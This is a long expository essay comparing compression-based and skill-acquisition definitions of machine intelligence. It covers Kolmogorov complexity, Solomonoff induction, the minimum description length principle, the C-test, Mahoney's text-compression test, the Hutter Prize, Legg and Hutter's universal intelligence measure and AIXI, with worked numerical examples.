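# Intelligence as compression versus intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

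## Prediction, compression and the length of programs

Researchers have two rival formal definitions of machine intelligence. The older one grew out of algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can be and still output given data. Ray Solomonoff founded the field in the 1960s. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses that theory to score an agent by its expected reward across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses much of the same mathematics but defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill.

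Suppose one system has trained on billions of pages and predicts the text of an encyclopedia very well, while another has trained on very little but masters an unfamiliar game in ten minutes. Someone who thinks of intelligence as good prediction has a reason to call the text predictor more intelligent, while someone who thinks of it as fast learning has a reason to pick the game player, at least until somebody checks whether the text predictor could have learned the game too.

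Psychologists faced a version of this problem with people. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up over time. An adolescent may have about as much fluid intelligence as an adult, but usually has less crystallized intelligence because they have had less time to build it up. Legg and Hutter say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long the test allows. Solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, and blind trial and error will eventually solve many problems, so they equate intelligence with adapting as quickly as the problem permits. Chollet associates skill at particular tasks with crystallized intelligence, and the ability to acquire skills with fluid intelligence. The two accounts sound fairly similar in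 words but differ in their formulas, and explaining the formulas requires some mathematical tools.

### A predictor is a compressor

A sender who wants to transmit a text without loss in as few bits as possible can use a predictor that the receiver also has. At each step, the predictor assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Encoding a symbol that was given probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and about 0.014 bits for 0.99. The code length is the sum over the whole text. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that when the probabilities are the true ones, no lossless code has a shorter expected length.

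The string AAAABAAA takes 8 bits at one bit per symbol. We can compare this with its code length under two predictors. The first always gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The second starts with no information and counts symbols. After n symbols, of which a were A, it gives A a probability of (a + 1)/(n + 2) of coming next, a rule that goes back to Laplace. The code lengths in bits, rounded, are as follows:

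| Symbol | A | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictor | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4.58 |
| Counting predictor | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 6.17 |

The fixed predictor produces the shorter code because its designer built in the fact that A is common. For a string of eight Bs, it needs 18.6 bits, more than twice the uncompressed length, while the counting predictor needs 3.17. The code length for a single string therefore doesn't separate what was built into a predictor from what it learned from the string.

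Nobody can send 0.32 of a bit, so arithmetic coding, which dates from 1976, turns the whole message into one number. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities. With the fixed predictor, A gets the lower 80% and B the upper 20%. The coder keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that came, divides that part in the same way, and repeats this for each symbol. Four As shrink the interval to between 0 and 0.4096. The B narrows it to the top fifth of that, from 0.3277 to 0.4096, and three more As narrow it to between 0.3277 and 0.3696.

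The width of that last stretch is the product of the eight probabilities, 0.0419, and −log₂ of 0.0419 is 4.58, the total in the table. The sender identifies the stretch with the binary digits 010101. Fractions that begin with those digits run from 0.3281 to 0.3438, all inside the stretch, so six bits are enough. The receiver repeats the same divisions with the same predictor to recover the symbols. *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) puts the overhead of arithmetic coding at no more than about 2 bits for the entire message, which is noticeable for eight symbols but negligible for a billion.

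Conversely, any compressor can be turned into a predictor. The predictor appends each possible next symbol to the data so far, measures how many bits longer the compressed file gets, and halves that symbol's probability for every extra bit. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and used it to continue half-finished rows of pixels from photographs. They gave the same task to Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Neither produced a coherent picture, though gzip's output was much noisier.

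The link is even closer for language models, because developers train them by minimising log-loss, which is this same code length. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) therefore treats learning to compress and language modelling as one activity. Neither side of the dispute contests the mathematics, but it does not show how much data and built-in knowledge went into the predictor before the bits were counted.

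### The shortest program

A counting rule like Laplace's can exploit a lopsided mix of symbols, but it is blind to most other patterns. It would find nothing to save in ABABABAB, for instance. Andrey Kolmogorov's measure of complexity allows for every pattern a computer could exploit. Fix a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

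$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the shortest program for the random digits generally has to contain them all. Most strings are similarly hard to compress, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits can therefore have a program that saves more than ten bits.

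The definition depends on U, and a string that is simple on one machine may be complicated on another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Let U′ be a second universal machine. Being universal, it can imitate U with the help of some program q. Put q in front of any program for U and the result is a program for U′, so

$$K_{U'}(x) \le K_U(x) + \ell(q)$$

The same argument works in the other direction with a different translator, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

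The theorem puts no limit on the size of the constant. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, however irregular, someone could design a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, by wiring the string into the machine. They call this "a philosophical nuisance" and assume that the reference machine is natural, meaning that short translators connect it to other natural machines. They also admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and that using the most natural machine as the standard for naturalness is circular. The constant matters little for a file of a billion bits, but the translator may well be longer than a sequence of ten or twenty symbols, about the size of an IQ test item. The theorem is then almost no help in deciding which of two such sequences is simpler.

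A harder limit is that no program can compute K. Suppose one could, and it was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The search loop and the number 1,000,000 add perhaps a few hundred bits, so a program of under 11,000 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist.

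Trying all short programs fails for a related reason. Some of them run forever, and no general method can tell those from the ones that are merely slow. One can instead run programs under a time limit and keep the shortest that has worked so far, which gives an upper bound on K that never rises. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) recommends Levin search for this, which divides running time among all candidate programs and gives more to the more probable ones. A practical compressor also gives an upper bound if one counts the length of the decompressor.

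### All programs, or only the shortest

Complexity becomes a method of prediction once it decides between explanations that fit the same data. Legg and Hutter use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues with 10, on the rule 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, and it continues with 58. Solomonoff induction keeps both rules, along with every other program whose output begins with the data, and weights each by its length:

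$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk means that the output may continue after x, and the sum leaves out programs that only add useless bits to a shorter one. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If the polynomial took 30 bits more to write than 2k, it would have about a billionth of the weight of 2k. M(x) is also the probability that U prints something beginning with x when coin tosses supply its program. The predicted probability of a next symbol is M of the data with that symbol added, divided by M of the data alone.

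The guarantee that makes this attractive takes two lines to derive. Delétang and colleagues give it for a mixture S of probabilistic predictors, which agrees with M up to a constant factor. Take any predictor q that a program of length ℓ(q) can compute. It sits in the mixture with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so S(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) times q(x). Taking logarithms,

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

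So the mixture never needs more bits than q does plus the length of q's program, and that extra length stays the same however long the data run. For a sequence that follows a fixed rule without randomness, Rathmanner and Hutter also bound the prediction error, measured at each step as 1 minus the probability given to the correct symbol. Summed over the whole infinite sequence, this error is at most ln 2 times the complexity of the sequence. For a rule of 100 bits, the total is at most about 69. Because the total is finite, the probability given to the correct symbol must converge to 1.

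Keeping all the programs matters for prediction, even though the shortest has the most weight. Rathmanner and Hutter write that the shortest program's contribution dominates the sum, so that M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). But predictions are ratios of such quantities, and approximating each quantity closely does not guarantee a close approximation of their ratio. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) studied a predictor that uses only the shortest program. It learns sequences that follow a fixed rule, though its probabilities for symbols that do not occur can take a long time to settle. When the data contain real randomness, it does not in general converge.

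Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives a small example of how predicting from the single best hypothesis can go wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses of equal weight. The true one is that the sequence is all 1s. Under each of the other 999, the sequence switches permanently from 1s to 0s at a different point. The single-best predictor scores each possible next symbol by the best hypothesis that predicts it. After a run of 1s, one surviving hypothesis predicts 0 and hundreds predict 1, but all have the same weight, so this predictor gives each symbol a probability of one half. It does this 999 times in a row. The mixture counts all the surviving hypotheses, so at the outset it gives 0 a probability of one in a thousand. The sum of squared differences from the true probabilities is about 500 for the single-best predictor and about 1.3 for the mixture.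 In general, the error bound for the single-best method grows with 1/w, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis, while the bound for the mixture grows only with ln(1/w).

Solomonoff induction has the same two problems as K. Its weights and predictions depend on the choice of reference machine, and nobody can compute M exactly, only approximate it from below without knowing how close the approximation is. The usual reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, because changing it alters the bound on prediction errors only by a constant (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that this reply fails for computable approximations, which lose the universal convergence it depends on. The objection seems right, but it counts much less against M as an ideal for measuring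 real predictors than against M as a method that a scientist or a machine could follow.

### Paying for the model

The sender and receiver of the earlier example shared a predictor, and nobody charged them for it. A two-part code does charge. The sender transmits a description of a model and then the data as encoded with that model, and picks the model ν that makes the total smallest:

$$L(x) = \min_\nu \left[\ell(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(x)\right]$$

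Here ℓ(ν) is the length of the model's description. Choosing models this way is the minimum description length principle, and it penalises memorising. A model that stores all the data reduces the second part to zero, but its own description is then as long as the data.

Including the bits needed to send the fixed predictor's value, 0.8, reverses the earlier result for AAAABAAA. If the sender has to pick that value from a list of eight candidates, specifying it takes 3 bits, which raises the fixed predictor's total from 4.58 to 7.58 bits. The counting predictor still needs only 6.17 bits because it has no such value to send. In either case, the sender and receiver both need a program for the prediction rule. The 3 extra bits would soon become negligible as the string got longer.

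If a large model's parameters count toward the compressed size, the total can far exceed the size of the original file. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The model reduced the file to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. But 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, and including them brought the total to 14,008% of the original. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) likewise counts the complexity of the model as part of the total description length. One can argue that the full size of such a general model should not be counted against a single gigabyte of text, and with unlimited data the parameters would become a negligible part of the total. Whether the encyclopedia reader from the opening question is a very good compressor or a very poor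 one still depends on whether the total includes what it learned in training.

Delétang and colleagues mention another way to count the total compressed size. The receiver starts with only the training script, decodes the data piece by piece, and trains the model on each piece, so that sender and receiver reach the same parameters without transmitting them. The total is then the length of the script plus the sequential code length, which includes the extra bits used while the model was still learning. Delétang and colleagues did not try this because they would have had to train the model once to encode and again to decode, which takes a great deal of compute for models of this size.

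## 1997 to 2006: tests of intelligence built on compression

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block later objected that a machine could pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The table would need an entry for everything the judge might have typed so far. If the judge types 500 characters, all lower-case letters or spaces, there are about 10⁷¹⁶ possibilities, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could build such a table, but *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that it is logically possible. In theory, then, an unintelligent machine could pass the test every time.

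Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed adding a requirement to the Turing test. In Legg and Hutter's summary, the machine must also have a compressed representation of the subject it talks about. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, describe the proposal as a Turing test with added problems of inductive inference, where the machine has to find the rule behind some data. Dowe and Hajek meant it partly as an answer to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. They considered inductive inference necessary for intelligence, though possibly not sufficient.

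Adding induction problems does not by itself exclude the table, because a table with a reply to every possible conversation already has a reply to every induction problem that fits into a conversation. Legg and Hutter say that Block's argument works against any test that considers only outward behaviour. To exclude the table, a tester has to look inside the machine and measure how much it stores. Dowe and Hajek seem to have accepted this, since the title of their 1998 version includes the word "non-behavioural".

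A limit on the space a machine takes up would exclude Block's table, but a limit on its Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed anyway, would let the table pass. Suppose a program models a human mind well enough to hold a conversation. A short loop could run it on every possible input and record the replies, which would produce Block's table. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not much more than the length of the mind program, even though the table itself would not fit into the universe. McDermott (2013) uses a related idea to challenge Block's premise, arguing that if a computational model of the mind is possible, the table could simply be an "optimized" version of that model, which makes it harder to dismiss as a trivial program.

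A limit on size is not enough either. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game would be short and would play perfectly, but it would take too long to be usable. In a live conversation, the judge will wait only so long for a reply, and this time limit combined with the size limit excludes both the giant table and the endless search. The remedy therefore works against Block's example, but only if the tester is willing to inspect the machine's insides. Legg and Hutter reject that kind of inspection. They require only that an agent perform well in a wide range of environments, regardless of how it works inside.

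### Sequence problems with a computed difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado arrived at a similar idea independently, and in 1998 they published a test that involves no conversation. In the C-test (the C stands for comprehension), the examinee continues letter sequences like those in many IQ tests. Some psychologists define intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity, and by that definition the most complex questions should be the hardest. Designers of ordinary IQ tests measure a question's difficulty by trying it on people, whereas Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado computed it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had hinted at this approach earlier, according to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013).

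Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, they used a variant by Leonid Levin that charges for running time as well as for length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \left[\ell(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(U, p, x)\right]$$

Time is the number of steps the reference machine U takes, so it doesn't depend on the speed of the physical computer. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt score of 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that runs for 8 steps scores 25 + 3 = 28, which is lower even though the program is longer.

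Including running time in a program's score makes the quantity computable. Suppose we have a program that prints x with a score of 30. Any lower-scoring program must be shorter than 30 bits and must finish in fewer than 2³⁰ steps. We can run all the candidates for that long and keep the lowest-scoring one that prints x, without knowing which of the others would run forever.

Kt is also a natural measure of difficulty because of its connection with Levin search, which halves a program's share of the running time for each extra bit of length. Completing a program of length ℓ that needs t steps takes roughly 2^ℓ × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t. Each additional unit of Kt therefore doubles the work of a blind search. However, Legg and Hutter note that the invariance theorem carries over to Kt only if the universal machines can simulate each other in linear time.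 If one machine takes at most c times as many steps as another, the logarithm grows by at most the constant log₂ c, but if it takes the square of the number of steps, the logarithm doubles and no constant bounds the difference.

One item in the test is the sequence a, d, g, j, which has a complexity of 9. A short program for it writes a, then repeatedly moves three letters along the alphabet and writes that letter, so the next letter is m. The complexity includes both the length of the program and the logarithm of its running time. If the program took 16 steps, time would account for 4 of the 9 units. An item of complexity 12 is the sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a sequence that goes backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that goes forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. By the Levin search calculation, a blind search needs about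 eight times as much work to solve this item as the first.

Like any finite sequence, a, d, g, j can continue in other ways. A program could store the four letters and repeat them, making the next letter a. The intended program is shorter because it stores only a starting letter and a step size. Showing more of the sequence increases the difference in length, because the repeating program has to store each added letter. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado kept items unambiguous by requiring that no rival pattern have a complexity close to that of the shortest one.

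This requirement also somewhat reduces the dependence on the choice of reference machine, since a clear winner on one machine is more likely to remain the winner on another. The effect is limited for items this short, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concede that the constraints minimised both the ambiguity and the dependence on the machine but did not completely solve either. The use of letters also requires the examinee to know the alphabet and its order, which the complexity calculation treats as given.

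For the score, Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives this formula:

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^e \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\, \text{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h})$$

The examinee π faces N randomly chosen sequences at each difficulty h, up to a maximum of H. Hit is 1 for a correct continuation and 0 for a wrong one, so the inner sum is the share of correct answers at one difficulty. The exponent e sets how much more the hard items count, and with e = 0 all difficulties count equally. The choice of e can change who comes out ahead, as this invented example with only three levels of difficulty shows:

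| Examinee | Share correct at 9 | Share correct at 12 | Share correct at 14 | Score with e = 0 | Score with e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 16.5 |

Hernández-Orallo tried the test on people, with items of difficulty 7 to 14. The share of correct answers fell as the computed difficulty rose, and people's scores correlated with their results on an ordinary IQ test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call that correlation high, while Hernández-Orallo describes the experiments as preliminary. The difficulty result is more interesting because the formula for difficulty contains no information about people, yet it predicted which questions they would get wrong. The correlation with IQ is less surprising because the items look so much like IQ items.

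We can't infer much about machines from either result. A person who does well on letter sequences usually does well on other mental tasks, but a programmer can write software that does nothing except continue letter sequences. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a small program that regularly scored close to 100, the supposed human average, on IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo had planned to give the C-test to machines, but Sanghi and Dowe's result helped lead him to conclude later that the test covers at most part of intelligence. Even so, when Legg and Hutter surveyed the field in 2007, they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

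### Comprehension without exceptions

Hernández-Orallo defined intelligence as the ability to comprehend rather than the ability to compress. He defined comprehension as finding the predominant pattern in the evidence. He also required the pattern to be "projectible", meaning that it explains every symbol in the sequence.

Suppose that a sequence of 1,000 letters follows the rule of moving three letters along, except in five places. Uncompressed, it takes about 4,700 bits. A compressor can encode the rule and then list the exceptions, using about 10 bits for each position and 5 for each letter, or 75 bits in all. This compresses the sequence very well, but in Hernández-Orallo's sense the compressor has not comprehended it, because it has recorded five of the letters without explaining them. Suppose the exceptions also follow a rule, which is that the sequence repeats a letter at every two-hundredth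 place. Someone who notices this can predict the sixth exception, while someone who has only the list will get it wrong. Their code lengths differ by only a few dozen bits out of 4,700, so a test that measures only total bits would barely register the difference.

The distinction separates explanation from prediction more generally. Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture of programs, whereas Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reserve the word "induction" for finding the single most plausible model, usually with some explanation of the observations. In their example from physics, a weighted average of Ptolemy's, Newton's and Einstein's theories might predict a planet's motion well, but it would not be an account of the laws of nature.

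Requiring a pattern without exceptions works well in a test, because every sequence there comes from a rule. It works less well on observations of the world, many of which contain noise. No short rule explains every digit of a noisy measurement, and someone who insists on explaining them all will end up with a program that stores the noise. A two-part code can leave the noise in its data part. Comprehension in the C-test's sense is therefore stricter than good compression, and fewer kinds of data allow it.

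### Text compression as a replacement for the Turing test

Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, wanted to replace the Turing test's pass-or-fail verdict with a number. He proposed having the machine predict ordinary English text and scoring it by the resulting code length.

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that compressing text optimally is harder than winning the imitation game. Let L be the probability distribution of a person's answers to the judge's questions, M the distribution of the machine's answers, and J the distribution that the judge expects from a person. We can measure how human the machine's answers look to the judge by the average number of bits needed to encode them with the judge's expectations:

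$$H_J(M) = -\sum_x M(x) \log_2 J(x)$$

Mahoney assumes the judge takes the machine for the human if this number is lower than the number for the real human, H_J(L). Suppose people answer a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and the judge knows this. The human's answers then average 0.97 bits. A machine that always answers "yes" averages only 0.74 bits, so it wins because its answers are more typical than a real person's. If the judge wrongly expects "yes" 80% of the time, the machine wins by a wider margin, with 0.32 bits against 1.12.

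Real judges can be wrong about people. Legg and Hutter mention a human who failed a Turing test because, as one judge explained, no human could know that much about Shakespeare. Sanghi and Dowe briefly consider testing programs on the judge's job of telling people from machines.

The compression test reverses the roles by using the machine's probabilities to encode what people actually wrote, so the average code length is H_M(L). The machine that always answers "yes" gives "no" a probability of zero, so its code length becomes infinite the first time a person says "no". Only a machine whose probabilities are exactly 60% and 40% reaches the minimum of 0.97 bits. The compression test is stricter in this respect, because a machine can't succeed by always giving the most likely answer.

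This argument concerns perfect compression and does not establish that a machine that compresses fairly well is fairly close to passing the Turing test, so Mahoney needed a pass mark. In a longer paper, Mahoney (1999) set it at 1.3 bits per character, for text reduced to the 26 letters in a single case and the space. This number was an upper bound on the information in written English, taken from experiments in which people predicted texts character by character. People use vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of the world to make these predictions. Anyone who reads "she took the cake out of the o" can guess the next letter, but a program that only counts letters would have trouble.

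Legg and Hutter put the best compressors of their time at about 1.5 bits per character and people at about 1. At those rates, a text of 100 million characters would take up 18.75 and 12.5 megabytes respectively. They explain that closing this gap could help a machine pass the Turing test, which it fails when it produces a sentence that would be improbable for a human. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could estimate how probable each sentence is at any point in a conversation.

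Large language models have since gone below these figures, at least by one measure. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, or about 0.66 bits per byte. This result is only loosely comparable with Mahoney's mark, because Wikipedia pages contain capital letters, punctuation and formatting codes, and because the compressed size does not include the model's parameters.

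### The Hutter Prize

Mahoney's idea became a public contest in 2006 with the Hutter Prize, officially the Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge. The prize grew out of his Large Text Compression Benchmark and a separate proposal by Jim Bowery, the C-Prize. Entrants had to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. According to Legg and Hutter, the rationale is that such an extract is a reasonable sample of world knowledge, so a program that compresses it very well must have a good model of the world as well as of English.

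Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, adds that good models of text would help with practical problems such as speech recognition, reading printed characters and translation. A speech recogniser often has to choose between two sentences that sound nearly the same, and it can pick the one that is more probable as English. Mahoney considers modelling natural language "AI-hard", meaning that a full solution would amount to artificial intelligence in Turing's sense.

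The prize counts the size of the decompressor along with the size of the compressed file. Otherwise, an entrant could put the whole extract inside the decompressor and submit an almost empty compressed file. Such a decompressor would be a version of Block's look-up table, containing the right output without any model of the text's structure. Under the rule, copying the extract into the program doesn't reduce the total size, and a built-in one-megabyte dictionary helps only if it shrinks the rest of the entry by more than one megabyte. The rule thus puts into practice what Dowe and Hajek asked for, without anyone having to judge what a compressed representation looks like.

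Under this rule, a model like Chinchilla would lose however well it predicted the text, because its parameters take up 1,400 times as much space as the 100-megabyte extract. A competitive program has to start small and learn mostly from the extract as it encodes or decodes. Its result therefore includes the extra bits it needs while it is still learning, as sequential code length does, and benefits little from knowledge that others acquired beforehand.

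The count leaves out the programmers' work. They know in advance which file they have to compress, and they can try thousands of designs on it and submit the best. The design choices that end up in the program add bits to the count, but the search for them does not. A new record may therefore be due largely to the programmers' intelligence and only a little to the program's, and we can't tell from the file size alone how much each contributed.

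### Compressors, children and spectators

Although the prize is named after Hutter, he and Legg were unsure how easily anyone could turn a strong compressor into a general AI. A compressor predicts what comes next, but an agent must also have goals and choose actions that achieve them. The compressed size also doesn't show where an improvement came from. A program gets the same credit for saving a hundred kilobytes through better handling of Wikipedia's formatting codes as it does through better knowledge of geography.

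According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, defenders of compression tests reply that induction also requires memory to store and retrieve observations, and deduction to check whether a model agrees with them. A good general compressor would therefore plausibly need much of what an intelligent agent needs, but compressing data would not give it practice in acting.

Legg and Hutter also consider a young child, who knows a great deal about how to interact with the world but hardly anything that would help with an encyclopedia written for adults. On this test the child would do worse than a dull program with good statistics about English spelling. The objection is strongest against Mahoney's original version, which does not count the examinee's prior knowledge against the score. The Hutter Prize does count it, but still uses adult knowledge as the learning material, so a poor result could reflect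 unfamiliar material as much as a poor ability to learn.

The C-test doesn't use an encyclopedia, but Legg and Hutter criticize it for a different reason. The examinee says how a sequence continues, but its answers don't affect the sequence. They argue that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator", because one has to choose actions carefully, knowing they may affect the future. A robot exploring a building has to decide which door to open, and that decision affects what it sees next. Continuing a, d, g, j requires no such planning. Hernández-Orallo had already suggested a more interactive version for examinees that don't understand language. They would receive the items one at a time and get the correct answer, or a reward or penalty, after each guess. They could then learn from their mistakes during the test, but their guesses would still not change which letters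 came next.

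## 2000 to 2015: universal intelligence and its dependence on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that also covers agents whose choices have consequences. They reviewed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula states this almost word for word in mathematics.

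### Agents, environments and rewards

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written π, is any rule that gives a probability to each possible action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that does the same for observations and rewards.

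The goal is part of the environment because a tester can't explain a task to a machine that doesn't understand language, just as nobody can explain a maze to a rat. The environment rewards success, and the agent has to work out what counts as success. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent may therefore score low either because it couldn't solve the task or because it never found out what the task was.

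Their first example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one. If each coin landed heads 80% of the time, two heads would come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. An intelligent player would eventually notice this and start guessing two.

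To turn rewards into a score, one has to decide how long to wait. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another averages 0.2 during 80 cycles of exploration and earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the explorer is far behind, with 36 against 90, but it catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. The usual remedy is a discount rate that shrinks later rewards, but then the ranking of the two agents depends on the rate somebody chose. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent in an environment is then its expected total reward:

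$$V^\pi_\mu = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Each environment now has its own time preference. When an environment gives most of its reward early, slow learners miss it, so the measure gives higher scores to agents that learn from few observations. It does not account for how much computation they use.

### Weighting by complexity

The "wide range" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The outcomes themselves may be random, since a short program can state the odds of a coin toss without predicting any toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter borrow the weights of Solomonoff induction and give each one 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of its description. The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its values:

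$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

With these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations should do better on average, though the preference sometimes fails. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th round, any sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes then. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better in this environment, but the same game without the shooting should have a shorter description and therefore count for more.

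A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. But they weight environments by the complexity of the full description, because Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, applies to an agent's model of the whole environment.

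An invented example with three environments shows how steeply the weights fall. A specialist earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns half the reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 | 0.5 |
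| Υ | | | 0.001 | 0.141 |

The generalist scores over 140 times as much as the specialist. Even an agent that earned 0.004 in environment A and nothing anywhere else would score slightly higher than the specialist.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program. Deep Blue's value is high in the environment that describes chess, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. The simple program keeps statistics on the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would find something to exploit in almost any environment with some structure. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless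 until people reworked it.

Legg and Hutter also compare the simple program with two improved versions. One remembers the last two cycles instead of one, which lets it succeed in an environment that rewards only alternating between two actions. The other also plans two steps ahead. It does better on a playground slide, where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding brings more than five times the reward of resting. The scores rise in the expected order, but Legg and Hutter chose agents that are easy to compare. They say that one usually can't determine from theory which of two more complex agents scores higher, and they don't know how well a human would do.

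### The agent with the highest score

The theoretical agent AIXI gets the maximum possible score. Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as a theory without parameters, and argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He and Legg later derived Υ from a ranking of agents that he had built around AIXI.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces AIXI to two otherwise unconnected theories, one for planning and one for prediction. The planning theory is sequential decision theory. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that knows the true environment μ. For each action it could take, the agent considers every possible response from the environment and its probability, then its own best action after each response, and so on to the end of its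 lifetime. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter considers this problem trivial in principle because the agent knows the environment.

A real agent doesn't know μ. The predictive part therefore replaces μ with ξ, a mixture of all computable environments with the same weights as in Υ:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

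Here a₁ to a_t are the agent's actions, e₁ to e_t are the observations and rewards it receives, and ν runs over the environments. This is Solomonoff induction with actions added. After each response, weight shifts towards the environments that gave that response a high probability. AIXI is the agent that plans as if ξ were the true environment. It maximises Υ almost by definition, because an agent's value in ξ is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments.

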